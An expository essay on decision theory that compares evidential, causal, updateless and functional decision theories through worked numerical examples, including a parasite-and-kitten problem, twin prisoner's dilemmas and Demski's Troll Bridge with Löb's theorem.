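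The act-based agent works backwards from the kitten. Meeting one lowers its credence that it is infected to 1/6, since healthy agents meet kittens more often. Given that it then doesn't pet the kitten, the credence is 1/21, and given that it does, 4/9. Not petting is worth about −0.48 and petting about −3.44, so it wouldn't pet. Without the doctor, it has a 0.4 chance of falling ill at once and a 0.6 chance of meeting a kitten, so skipping the doctor is worth

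0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) ≈ −4.29

The doctor costs only 4, so the act-based agent goes.

A causal agent that meets a kitten keeps its credence at 1/6 whichever act it considers, so it would pet the kitten. Skipping the doctor is then worth −4.4, so the causal agent goes to the doctor, like the evidential agent. After the visit neither agent meets a kitten, so they differ only in what they would have done if they had met one.

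The policy-based agent stays at home. As Everitt and colleagues explain it, this agent takes into account from the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one. Not petting kittens is evidence of good health, so seeing the doctor seems like a waste of money. They calculate that skipping the doctor is worth about −3.55 to this agent.

The figure depends on a meaningless second act in the calculation. In the tree that Everitt and colleagues draw, an infected agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten has no further choice to make. Their calculation nevertheless gives it a second act, which has an even chance of matching the plan. This is allowed because their formal model has an act at every step. Without the extra act, every history in which the agent falls ill straight away fits the plan automatically, whereas only 70% of the histories with a kitten do. Conditioning on the plan then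 lowers the chance of meeting a kitten from 60% to about 51%. Since the kitten is a sign of health, skipping the doctor is now worth about −5.12, and the policy-based agent sees the doctor after all.

The verbal explanation fits a different event better. Suppose that "having the policy" means being disposed not to pet kittens, whether or not the agent ever encounters one, and that 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have this disposition. An agent with the disposition is infected with probability 0.2, so skipping the doctor is worth −2.

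| What the agent conditions or intervenes on | Skip the doctor, don't pet | See the doctor | Goes to the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next act | −4.29 | −4 | Yes |
| Acts fit the policy, with a meaningless act after illness | −3.55 | −4 | No |
| Acts fit the policy, without that act | −5.12 | −4 | Yes |
| Disposition not to pet | −2 | −4 | No |
| Causal intervention | −5 (−4.4 with petting) | −4 | Yes |

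Everitt and colleagues think that evidential agents do badly in problems of this kind. Whether staying at home is a mistake depends on where the disposition comes from. If people who wouldn't pet a kitten really are infected only 20% of the time, an agent that knows it is one of them has a good reason to save the fee, and a causal agent with the same knowledge would save it too. But Demski's complaint about the smoking lesion also applies here. If the agent declines to pet the kitten only because it follows EDT, its disposition is no sign of health, and it loses 5 on average by skipping the doctor. The complaint has more force here because the agent forgoes a treatment that works.

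### An agent that plans again at every step

The policy-based agent resembles updateless EDT in that it conditions on a whole policy, but it differs in two ways. At each step it adds its latest observation to h and re-evaluates its remaining options. It must also satisfy what Everitt and colleagues call time consistency, the restriction that kept it from planning to look and then one-box in Newcomb with Looking.

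Schwarz has useful terms for this, although he introduces them for sequences of choices in which no new information arrives. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be a rational choice for an agent whose options were whole plans. It is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally choose each act in it when the time came. An updateless agent requires only that a plan be choosable, while the policy-based agent also requires that it be implementable.

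MacDermott and colleagues point out that comparing policies instead of acts makes almost no difference if the agent still conditions on its observations. They find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which such an agent would choose differently by comparing policies.

Time consistency costs the policy-based agent some money in Newcomb-like problems, but it also protects the agent from a strange kind of reasoning that an updateless agent isn't protected from. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something highly improbable if it rained. They answer that it couldn't, because most such plans aren't time consistent, since the improbable act would usually not be the best one once it was raining.

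### Planning to throw away the umbrella

This invented example illustrates the problem with numbers. The chance of rain is 0.5. A dry day gives the agent a utility of 100, and a wet day gives it 0. If it rains, the agent can open its umbrella (a) or throw it in the river (b), which lowers its utility by 50. If it stays dry, the agent has no choice to make. The agent expects to do b with probability 0.01 if it rains.

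Suppose first that having a policy means that the actual history fits it. The plan to do b fits every dry history, with total probability 0.5, and the few wet histories in which the agent throws the umbrella away, with total probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. So

P(no rain | b if it rains) = 0.5 / 0.505 ≈ 0.99

Planning to throw away the umbrella appears to make a dry day almost certain. But if having the policy instead means having a disposition, and nothing that affects the weather also affects the agent's dispositions, the chance of a dry day stays at 0.5.

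| Meaning of "having the policy" | Chance of no rain, given the plan to do b | Value of planning a | Value of planning b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history fits it | 0.99 | 50.25 | 98.51 |
| The agent has the disposition | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |

On the first definition, updateless EDT plans to throw the umbrella away and does so when it rains, so it averages 25 instead of 50. Everitt and colleagues' policy-based agent can't adopt this plan, because it knows that it would prefer the umbrella once it was raining. Updateless CDT also opens the umbrella, because no policy about umbrellas affects the weather.

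Evaluating from an earlier point doesn't help in the rain example. In XOR blackmail, the useless correlation appeared when the homeowner read the letter, so evaluating from before the letter removed it. In the rain example, the correlation comes from counting an untested plan as one that the agent has followed, and it exists only until the agent sees the rain.

The recommendation is also unstable. An agent that finds itself planning to do b should raise its credence that it would do b in the rain, and as that credence rises, dry weather becomes less likely given the plan. The plan to do b has the higher value while the credence is below about 35%, and the plan to open the umbrella has the higher value above that. An agent that keeps revising its credence is therefore driven back towards 35% from either side.

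Time consistency also gives only partial protection, and Everitt and colleagues allow for this by saying "most" in their answer. If throwing the umbrella away did not lower the agent's utility, both plans would be time consistent, and the plan to do b would still have a much higher value. Their parasite problem contains this kind of tie. Nothing depends on what an infected agent does after falling ill, so no act at that point is worse than another. If the plan prescribed something that the agent thought it would do only 1% of the time, skipping the doctor would be worth about −0.57.

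Nor does the trouble affect only strange plans. In counterfactual mugging, suppose that Omega's forecast is perfect and that the agent thinks it equally likely that it would pay or refuse on tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent never gets to do either, so every heads history fits both policies, whether or not Omega hands over the $10,000. If having a policy means that the history fits it, the values before the toss are

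Pay: (0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100) / 0.75 = $3,300

Refuse: (0.25 × $10,000) / 0.75 ≈ $3,333

Updateless EDT would refuse to pay even from the earliest ex ante point, where updateless CDT pays. Paying has an evidential value of $4,950 and refusing has a value of $0 only under the dispositional definition, on which an agent with the refusing policy never receives the reward.

### What it could mean to have a policy

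Philosophers ran into the same problem when they asked what a plan is. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, treat a plan as a set of conditionals joined by "and", such as "if it rains, I do *a*, and if it stays dry, I go out". They work with desirability, the quantity EDT maximises, and ask how to understand the "if".

One option is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. On that reading, "if it rains, I do b" is true on every dry day, so an agent counts as having the plan whenever what actually happens fits it. Huttegger and Rothfus report Rothfus's earlier result that an agent which ranks plans by desirability on this reading can be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it may think a plan best at the outset and later reject the rest of it. They explain that a plan can look attractive because it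 is good evidence of a pleasant outcome, even though a rival plan does at least as well however things turn out. The plan to throw away the umbrella has this defect.

They prefer the indicative conditional, following Richard Bradley's theory of conditionals. Considering an indicative conditional means supposing that its "if" part is actually true. Their example is a job applicant with very low self-esteem. If a grand law firm did in fact offer her a job, she would conclude that the firm wasn't so grand, so she plans to decline any such offer. She can consistently add that if the firm she now has in mind were to make her an offer, accepting would be best. They argue that her plan should follow the first line of thought, because a plan has to tell her what to do given the evidence she would have if she got an offer.

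The argument uses two conditions on desirability. The first is that "if α, then β" is at least as desirable as "if α, then γ" exactly when "α and β" is at least as desirable as "α and γ". The second is that when the "if" clauses cover every possibility without overlap, the desirability of the whole plan is the sum of the desirabilities of its conditionals. The second condition implies that the best plan must contain the best response to each observation, since otherwise the agent could improve the plan by swapping in a better response. The first implies that the agent will also prefer that response once it has made the observation. Huttegger and Rothfus conclude that an agent that ranks plans this way and updates by ordinary conditioning will never reject the rest of its best plan.

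Requiring the best plan to still look best after each observation rules out the umbrella plan, since being out in the rain is better with an umbrella than without one. But it also removes everything that made updateless EDT different from EDT. An evidential agent that sees two full boxes has to take the $1,000, so it must plan from the beginning to do so. For the same reason, it plans to refuse to pay Omega after tails and to pay the XOR blackmailer when the letter comes. Huttegger and Rothfus hold that possibilities that turn out not to be actual are of no concern to someone making a plan. An updateless agent that pays after tails acts for the sake of such a possibility, so anyone who accepts their account of planning must reject updatelessness.

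MacDermott and colleagues' policy node makes the dispositional reading precise, since updateless EDT can condition on the node and updateless CDT can intervene on it. In the rain example, no arrow connects the weather to the policy, so the chance of rain is 0.5 under every policy. In the parasite problem, an arrow runs from the parasite to the policy, so the policy is still evidence of infection. Conditioning on a disposition thus keeps correlations from a common cause or a predictor and removes those that arise only because nobody tested the plan.

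The drawback is that the agent must have beliefs about more things. A probability distribution over what agents do and see doesn't determine how many of the infected agents that never met a kitten would have petted one. The value of −2 rests on the assumption that their dispositions match those of the infected agents that did meet one. MacDermott and colleagues say that an ordinary EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents and recording what they saw, what they did and how they fared. An updateless EDT agent also needs data on their policies, and it can't learn from behaviour alone how an agent would respond to something that agent hasn't yet encountered. An updateless CDT agent could in principle learn what it needs from an experiment that assigned policies to agents at random.

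Wei Dai's version conditions on another event, that the agent's source code returns a given policy. MacDermott and colleagues say his theory seems to disagree with their updateless EDT on the smoking lesion. A likely reason is that a parasite or a lesion can influence which program an agent runs, but not what a given program returns. An agent that already knows its own code would learn nothing about its health from the output, so in the parasite problem it would see the doctor, as the causal agent does. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to call the theory causal, with a notion of causation that covers logical consequences.

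Changing either the definition of the event the agent conditions on or the time of evaluation can change the answer. Suppose an updateless EDT agent faces the parasite problem without the meaningless act, and evaluates its policies after it may have caught the parasite. It sees the doctor if having a policy means that the history fits it, but stays at home if having a policy means having a disposition. Under the dispositional definition, the agent would still see the doctor if it settled its policy before it could have been infected, when nothing about it predicts infection. Its policy would then be no evidence about its health, as with the lesion that develops at twenty.

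## Prisoner's dilemmas between copies and near-copies

So far, the agent's choice has correlated with a prediction, a gene or a parasite. It can also correlate with the choice of another agent that reasons the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other does, each agent gets more by defecting, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Now suppose the second agent is a copy of the first.

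Let r be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The evidential values are

Evid(cooperate) = 3r

Evid(defect) = r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

EDT therefore cooperates if r is above 5/7, or about 71.4%. A causal agent that regards the copy's choice as settled, and thinks it will cooperate with probability p, calculates

Caus(cooperate) = 3p

Caus(defect) = 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

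Defecting is better by 1 + p, so CDT defects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that philosophers treat this as a form of Newcomb's problem because each player, by cooperating, in effect fills the other's opaque box. If mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each, mutual defection pays $1,000 each and a lone defector gets $1,001,000, EDT cooperates whenever r is above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. The payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 require a much higher r because defecting gains more relative to what the other player's cooperation is worth.

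Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) proposed a new definition of equilibrium to justify cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

### Before and after the copying

If the agent chooses its policy before it is copied, that choice causes both its own act and its copy's. A policy of cooperating then has a causal value of 3 and one of defecting has 1, so updateless CDT cooperates. If the agent chooses after the copying, its choice has no effect on the copy, so updateless CDT defects. The copy reasons identically, so each of them gets 1.

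| Ex ante point | Evidential value (cooperate / defect) | Causal value (cooperate / defect) | Which theory cooperates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | Both |
| After the copying | 3 / 1 | 1.5 / 3 (p = 0.5) | EDT only |

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the same switch from a programmer's point of view in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. According to CDT, a programmer who can change one agent's code after the copy is made should make that agent defect. But a programmer writing code that will later face its own copy should not write a CDT agent.

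The copy need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to make the same choice 90% of the time. With r at 0.9, an evidential agent values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 1.4. If the mismatches occur because the copying process reverses the agent's policy one time in ten, updateless CDT assigns the same values when it evaluates the options before the copying. When it evaluates them afterwards, it ignores the 90% match.

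This works only if the two agents share a past. If two teams independently build agents that reason in nearly the same way, no earlier choice by either agent could have caused both acts. A causal theory can then recommend cooperation only if it uses a kind of dependence other than earlier events causing later ones.

### One algorithm, two agents

Functional decision theory supplies such a dependence by treating both acts as consequences of a single algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agents to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too. The calculators may have different designs, as long as they compute the same function.

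An agent in this position considers what would happen if the algorithm returned "cooperate" and what would happen if it returned "defect". At least one of these suppositions is a logical counterfactual, which, unlike an ordinary counterfactual, does not describe a way the world could have gone. A fixed algorithm with a fixed input has only one possible output, so supposing that it returned something else is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals a number other than 7336.

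Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding the difficulty by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different algorithm. But the agent would still have to make the same impossible supposition, because it would have to imagine its twin, or anyone predicting it, behaving as though the agent's actual algorithm had given the other algorithm's answer. They regard the problem as technical, since mathematicians already reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

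If we grant the method, exact twins cooperate, because both would get 3 if their algorithm returned "cooperate" and 1 if it returned "defect". It doesn't matter when the copying took place, or whether there was any, because an algorithm's output doesn't depend on when it is run.

### Two approximations of one ideal

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, challenges the step from exact twins to similar ones. Its author states the algorithmic versions of the two updateless theories in parallel. Each chooses the policy that maximises one of these sums over outcomes o:

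UCDT: Σ U(o) · P("UCDT returns π" □→ o)

UEDT: Σ U(o) · P(o | "UEDT returns π")

The symbol □→ stands for the counterfactual "if the first were true, the second would be", which here is a logical counterfactual.

No real agent can compute either sum exactly. It might estimate expected utilities from random samples, or use rules of thumb when planning becomes too hard. Two agents that accept the same ideal theory will probably take different shortcuts, and then they are running different algorithms. In the post's graph, arrows run from the ideal theory at the top to each agent's approximation, and from each approximation to that agent's act. Given the ideal theory's recommendation, the two approximations are independent.

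When the first agent intervenes on the output of its own approximation, the intervention cuts the arrow from the ideal to that approximation. The ideal, the other approximation and the other agent's act all keep their previous probabilities. An agent using the causal theory therefore compares cooperation and defection against an opponent whose probability of cooperating is fixed, and it defects. If the agent instead conditions on the output, the arrow stays in place. Learning that its own approximation returned "cooperate" then makes it more likely that the ideal recommends cooperating, and therefore that the other agent will cooperate too.

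The post gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how accurate the approximations have to be. Suppose each agent independently does what the ideal recommends with probability q and otherwise does the opposite. Beforehand, the ideal is equally likely to recommend either act. The agents match if both follow the ideal or both depart from it, so

r = q² + (1 − q)²

With q = 0.9, r is 0.82. Cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, so updateless EDT cooperates. With q = 0.8, r is 0.68. Cooperating is then worth 2.04 and defecting 2.28, so updateless EDT defects. The threshold is at about q = 0.827. Two agents that each get the right answer 80% of the time are therefore not similar enough for updateless EDT to cooperate at these payoffs, even though they share an ideal.

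Updateless EDT also depends on the agent not knowing what the ideal recommends, a condition the post mentions only briefly, as the absence of "screening off". Suppose q is 0.9 and the agent has worked out that the ideal recommends cooperating. The other agent will then cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the first agent does, so defecting is worth 4.6 and cooperating 2.7, and the evidential formula favours defecting. If the agent is only 90% sure that the ideal recommends cooperating, defecting is still better, at 3 against about 2.67. With q = 0.9, the formula favours cooperating only when the agent's credence that the ideal recommends it is between about 9% and 85%.

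The ex ante point therefore matters here too, although the agent passes it by learning a logical fact rather than by observing something. Updateless EDT cooperates if it ranks policies before doing the calculation that reveals the ideal's answer, and may defect if it ranks them afterwards. Similarly, with the transparent boxes, seeing the million removed the correlation that the evidential agent had relied on.

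### How close is close enough?

A sentence in Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a functional decision theorist cooperate with a twin who runs a close approximation of her algorithm. The post's author accepts the argument for exact psychological twins but objects to this sentence, finding no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough.

Whether a close approximation is enough depends on where the differences arise. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a cosmic ray might strike one of their calculators and make it display the wrong number. This weakens the link between the calculators without eliminating it. In such a case both devices are running the same function, and the error happens afterwards. Suppose that both agents run one algorithm but that each of them, independently, has a 10% chance of doing the opposite of what it returns. If the algorithm returned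 "cooperate", an agent would expect

0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89

If it returned "defect", the agent would expect 1.29. The causal theory now cooperates, although the two agents match exactly as often as before.

| Relation between the agents | What the agent does with the graph | Value (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm, no errors | Intervenes on the algorithm | 3 / 1 |
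| One algorithm, each agent slips 10% of the time | Intervenes on the algorithm | 2.89 / 1.29 |
| Two approximations, each right 90% of the time | Intervenes on its own approximation | 1.5 / 3 |
| Two approximations, each right 90% of the time | Conditions on its own approximation | 2.46 / 1.72 |

If the algorithm is equally likely to return either answer, the pairs of agents in the second and third rows have exactly the same joint probabilities for their acts. The causal recommendation depends on which description is right, but no one could tell that from a record of what the agents did. Everitt and colleagues' result about hidden states had the same consequence for ordinary CDT.

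A causal agent might also cooperate because there is some chance that the two approximations are identical. The appendix *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* calculates how large this chance must be. Alice and Bob are "entangled" if their choices necessarily match. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, Alice should cooperate if her credence in being entangled exceeds (1 + c) / (3 + c), where c is the probability that Bob cooperates if they are not entangled. The threshold lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If c is 1/2, the threshold is 3/7, and the overall probability that their choices match is then 5/7, as before.

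The appendix assumes that Alice follows EDT, but the arithmetic is the same for a causal agent if "entangled" means "running exactly the same algorithm". The post's author replies that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, so the chance that two agents chose exactly the same one is too small. It is hard to see how that chance could reach a third, but with the million-dollar payoffs the threshold is only 0.1%, and the chance might well exceed that for two agents whose code comes from the same source.

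The same question comes up in Newcomb's problem. According to the post, the algorithmic version of updateless CDT one-boxes if Omega runs a perfect simulation, but it might two-box if Omega is merely a very good psychologist. If Omega instead approximates the agent's approximation, the output of the agent's algorithm affects the prediction, so the agent has good reason to one-box. In a prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could likewise have copied the agent's approximation and added some noise. The agent's choice would then affect the opponent's, but not the other way round.

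### Attempts to restore the shared algorithm

Two agents might follow the ideal exactly on easy problems and approximate it only on hard ones. A simple prisoner's dilemma is an easy problem, so both agents would consult the same part of the ideal theory, and intervening on that part would affect both acts. According to the post, this approach is just as fragile. The post's graphs represent an algorithm as a complete table of situations and recommended acts. If the agents disagree about whether even one situation is easy, their tables for easy problems differ, and they again share no node. An agent with more computing power would probably follow the ideal in more situations than its opponent.

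One could avoid matching the tables by giving each situation its own node. But the author doubts that the possibilities can always be divided into single situations in an obvious way, especially if they vary continuously, or that a limited agent could describe them all. Yudkowsky and Soares's equations already work one input at a time, because their agent intervenes on what its function returns for its particular beliefs, world-model and observations. Since the beliefs are part of the input, two agents that know slightly different things about the world consult different entries, even if they run identical code.

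Shared conventions might also help. People who can't communicate often settle on the same option because it stands out (a Schelling point), and there may similarly be a standard way to approximate a decision theory. The post calls this plausible but argues that it helps updateless EDT more than updateless CDT. A rough convention raises r, and updateless EDT only needs r to exceed a threshold, while updateless CDT needs a convention precise enough to make the algorithms identical.

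Another proposal, which the post credits to Lukas Finnveden, uses the arrows from the ideal to the approximations. Each agent knows that both approximations come from the ideal, so it could evaluate its options by imagining an intervention on the ideal. If an agent imagines following the ideal perfectly, and the other agent follows it 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so both agents would cooperate if they reasoned this way.

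The author isn't sure that the agents would have any such influence. If they don't, they are only pretending to have it, and the theory gives them no reason to act on the pretence. Even if they do have it, the author argues, cooperation still fails. Each agent imagines itself as the ideal reasoner, facing an opponent that also imagines itself as the ideal reasoner. That opponent believes it is in a game between two ideal reasoners, so it will cooperate, and the first agent concludes that it can safely defect. The second agent reasons the same way, so both defect. This argument requires the ideal theory to give separate answers for an ideal opponent and for one that only pretends to be ideal. The author admits that the proposal needs a formal statement before anyone can be confident about it.

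A commenter on the post questions the graph itself, arguing that people add logical nodes to a causal model because they help predict what will happen when an agent decides. Different agents may reasonably draw these nodes differently, the commenter writes, and the software's history doesn't determine how to draw them. On this view, an agent facing a near-copy may use one node for both algorithms and treat the differences as noise, which would move it from the third row of the table to the second.

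This is the most serious of the objections, because the post offers little support for its graph beyond intuition. Its author concedes having no great argument for drawing the approximations as effects of the ideal, and being unsure what causation between logical facts means. If the nodes are a matter of choice, the causal theory needs a rule for choosing them, and it doesn't yet have one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if two calculators both happen to be pink, neither one's colour depends on the other's, while their answers to the same sum do depend on a common function. A near-copy falls between these cases. An agent that merges the nodes whenever two acts correlate closely enough would get the evidential answer here, but it would also risk treating a lesion as dependent on the decision to smoke.

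The evidential version isn't guaranteed to cooperate either. Agents with little computing power may miss or misjudge the correlation. The post suggests that attending only to causal effects could be a way to approximate EDT with little computation. If so, a weak evidential reasoner might behave like a causal one and defect. Two developers might also start their systems from different simple principles and let them develop separately, which could leave r below 5/7. The post claims only that updateless EDT is preferable, other things being equal, for someone who wants an agent that reliably cooperates with similar opponents. It denies that any neutral measure of success would settle which theory is better.

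### Guards and inmates

Exact copies can run into trouble if they play different roles. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between a guard and an inmate. Someone clones a deterministic agent, assigns the two roles at random and tells each copy its own role. The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate 3. If both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate −1. If only the guard defects, the guard gets 6 and the inmate −5. If only the inmate defects, the guard gets −4 and the inmate 5.

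In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, a guard intervenes on the decision function's output for an agent that has learned it is a guard. The inmate's act depends on the function's output for an inmate, which the intervention leaves unchanged because a function can give different outputs for different inputs. The guard therefore treats the inmate's act as fixed and defects, and the inmate does the same. They get 0 and −1 when they could have had 4 and 3.

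Both answers might come from some deeper computation that the twins share. Adding that computation to the graph doesn't help, because intervening on the guard's answer cuts the arrow from the computation to that answer. The graph then has the same shape as the one with the two approximations, except that the agents differ in what they have seen.

An ordinary EDT agent keeps that arrow and can cooperate even after learning its role. If r is the probability that a twin in the other role acts the same way, cooperating is worth 8r − 4 to the guard and defecting is worth 6 − 6r. Both values are 1 lower for the inmate, so each cooperates if r is above 5/7, which happens to be the threshold from the symmetrical game.

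The post's author first concluded that an agent expecting this game would choose not to be a functional decision theorist. That would be an awkward result for the theory, since Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for recommending its own replacement. But the commenter Menotim pointed to Yudkowsky and Soares's stated preference for comparing whole policies, which they say makes a difference in some dilemmas with several agents. The post's author added this correction at the top. The objection applies to the equations Yudkowsky and Soares print, but not necessarily to the theory they prefer. Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory had the same fault and was repaired in the same way.

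Before the twins learn their roles, an agent has four policies to compare:

| Policy | Payoff as guard | Payoff as inmate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Defect only as guard | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Defect only as inmate | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The twins share a policy, so updateless EDT chooses to cooperate in both roles. Updateless CDT does too if it ranks the policies before the cloning or intervenes on the algorithm that both twins run.

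Comparing policies doesn't help if the agent already knows its role. A guard that cares only about its own payoff, and assumes that its twin will follow whatever policy it picks, ranks "defect only as guard" first, with a payoff of 6. The inmate ranks "defect only as inmate" first, with a payoff of 5. Each follows its own favourite, so both defect. The agent therefore has to compare policies ex ante, before it is too sure of its role. If g is its credence that it will be the guard, cooperating in both roles is worth 3 + g, defecting only as guard is worth 11g − 5, and defecting only as inmate is worth 5 − 9g. Cooperating in both roles ranks first as long as g is between 20% and 80%.

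*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* proposes the same remedy for ideal agents in asymmetric games, and compares it to the way John Rawls and John Harsanyi had people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. An agent built as a guard has never been unsure of its role, so it would have to evaluate its policies from a standpoint it never occupied. The post also considers extending the remedy to agents with unequal computing power, by having each rank policies as if it didn't know which had more. The stronger agent might then have to leave some of its power unused so that the weaker one could match its reasoning, and the author doubts anyone would want that.

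## Troll Bridge: disagreement about what follows from crossing

In the dilemma between near-copies, an updateless EDT agent could stop cooperating once it had worked out what the ideal theory recommended. In Troll Bridge, too, a logical discovery changes what evidential reasoning recommends. The agent proves something about its own behaviour and, because of that proof, misses a reward it could easily have had.

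Demski describes the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll destroys the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −10 if the troll destroys it. Wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

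### Löb's theorem

In the first version, the agent acts only on what it can prove. It reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Mathematicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA includes statements about what a program does and what PA itself proves. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof in it is no evidence that the statement is true.

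Kurt Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PA therefore can't prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P, because taking P to be a contradiction would establish consistency. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional for a given P only if it proves P itself.

To see why, suppose that PA proved the conditional but not P. Then PA with "not P" added as an axiom would be consistent. This larger system would prove that P has no proof in PA, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, since it applies to the larger system as well as to PA.

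### The proof

The agent knows its own code and the troll's. It looks first for a proof that crossing the bridge yields 10, then for a proof that staying off yields 10, and then for the same two proofs with 0 in place of 10. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds, and stays off if it finds none. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument takes place within PA:

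1. Suppose that PA proves D.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing brings 10 or that crossing brings 0. Together with D, either proof implies that the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't.
4. Anything follows from a false supposition, so PA also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". That is the first proof the agent looks for, and finding it makes the agent cross. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
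5. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves D, then D is true.

By Löb's theorem, line 6 gives a proof of D without suppositions. The agent can also prove that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it doesn't cross.

Some readers have doubted the step that uses Löb's theorem. Demski's first presentation supposes that the agent crosses, then supposes that D is provable, and applies the theorem while the first supposition is still in force. A commenter named Stuart pointed out that this isn't valid in general. Demski's later versions avoid the problem by taking the suppositions in the order given above. *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022) retells the argument informally, and its author had to correct a mistaken explanation and deny having claimed that whatever is provable is true.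 The argument needs this conditional only for D, and establishes it by examining the code.

D is true, but only because the agent never crosses, just as "If it rains, I throw away the umbrella" was true on dry days. A program whose only instruction is "cross" would get 10 from this troll if PA is consistent, as almost everyone believes.

Demski doesn't fault the first agent for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its logic is consistent. He objects that the agent is certain of disaster when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as if it could control the consistency of arithmetic by crossing.

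### An agent that can take risks

An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better, since it could cross while accepting a small risk that its logic is faulty. In Demski's second version, the agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. It normally takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility and stays off the bridge if the two are tied. But if it gives an act probability 0, it performs that act at once. This "chicken rule" stops the agent from ruling out an act by proving that it won't perform it, and avoids conditioning on an event of probability 0. The troll now destroys the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross.

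Suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent was certain that staying off was better, so it can't have crossed to maximize expected utility. The chicken rule must have made it cross, so the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, it follows that this is provable.

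To compare the two theories, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a fault in its logic has triggered the chicken rule. An agent that treats this fault as a settled factor calculates

Caus(cross) = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8

The agent that conditions on crossing gets

Evid(cross) = −10

Staying off the bridge is worth 0 on either theory. Crossing raises the evidential agent's credence in the fault from 1% to 100%, although crossing doesn't cause the fault. Demski notes that the evidential agent would give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid a loss as small as 0.000001, because it treats the loss as certain if it crosses.

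He calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion. It leads to both the crossing and the explosion, as the lesion leads to both smoking and cancer. An EDT agent avoids the act in both cases because the act is evidence of the hidden cause.

The tickle defence doesn't help here. The agent already has its complete source code, but it can't use its own logic to establish that the logic is sound. The earlier suggestion that EDT and CDT agree for any agent that knows its internal states before it starts calculating therefore needs another condition, which is that the agent also knows no fault in its logic will affect the calculation.

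Demski's old objection to the smoking lesion was that nobody had explained how the statistics could be true of EDT agents. In Troll Bridge, the correlation follows from the agent's code and the troll's rule. But the correlation exists only because the agent would refuse to cross if it found a proof that crossing leads to disaster. If the agent would cross despite such a proof, its crossing wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong, and line 5 would fail.

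### Before and after the proof

An agent's knowledge at its ex ante point can include proofs as well as observations. An agent may have seen the bridge and read the troll's code but not yet worked out what follows. Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy from such a point, with an action for each proof the agent might later find.

Suppose that before finding the proof, the agent does not treat crossing as evidence of a fault, so its credence in an explosion is 1% whether or not it crosses.

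| Ex ante point | Evidential value (cross / stay off) | Value with the fault held fixed (cross / stay off) | Which theory crosses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 9.8 / 0 | 9.8 / 0 | Both |
| After the proof | −10 / 0 | 9.8 / 0 | CDT only |

In XOR blackmail, an evidential agent chose better if it evaluated its policies before the letter arrived, and here it chooses better if it evaluates them before the proof. If it really does adopt the policy of crossing whatever it proves, the proof of disaster no longer goes through, so the agent will never have to ignore it. (The second row therefore describes an agent that had adopted no such policy. For a causal agent, there would be no proof to find.)

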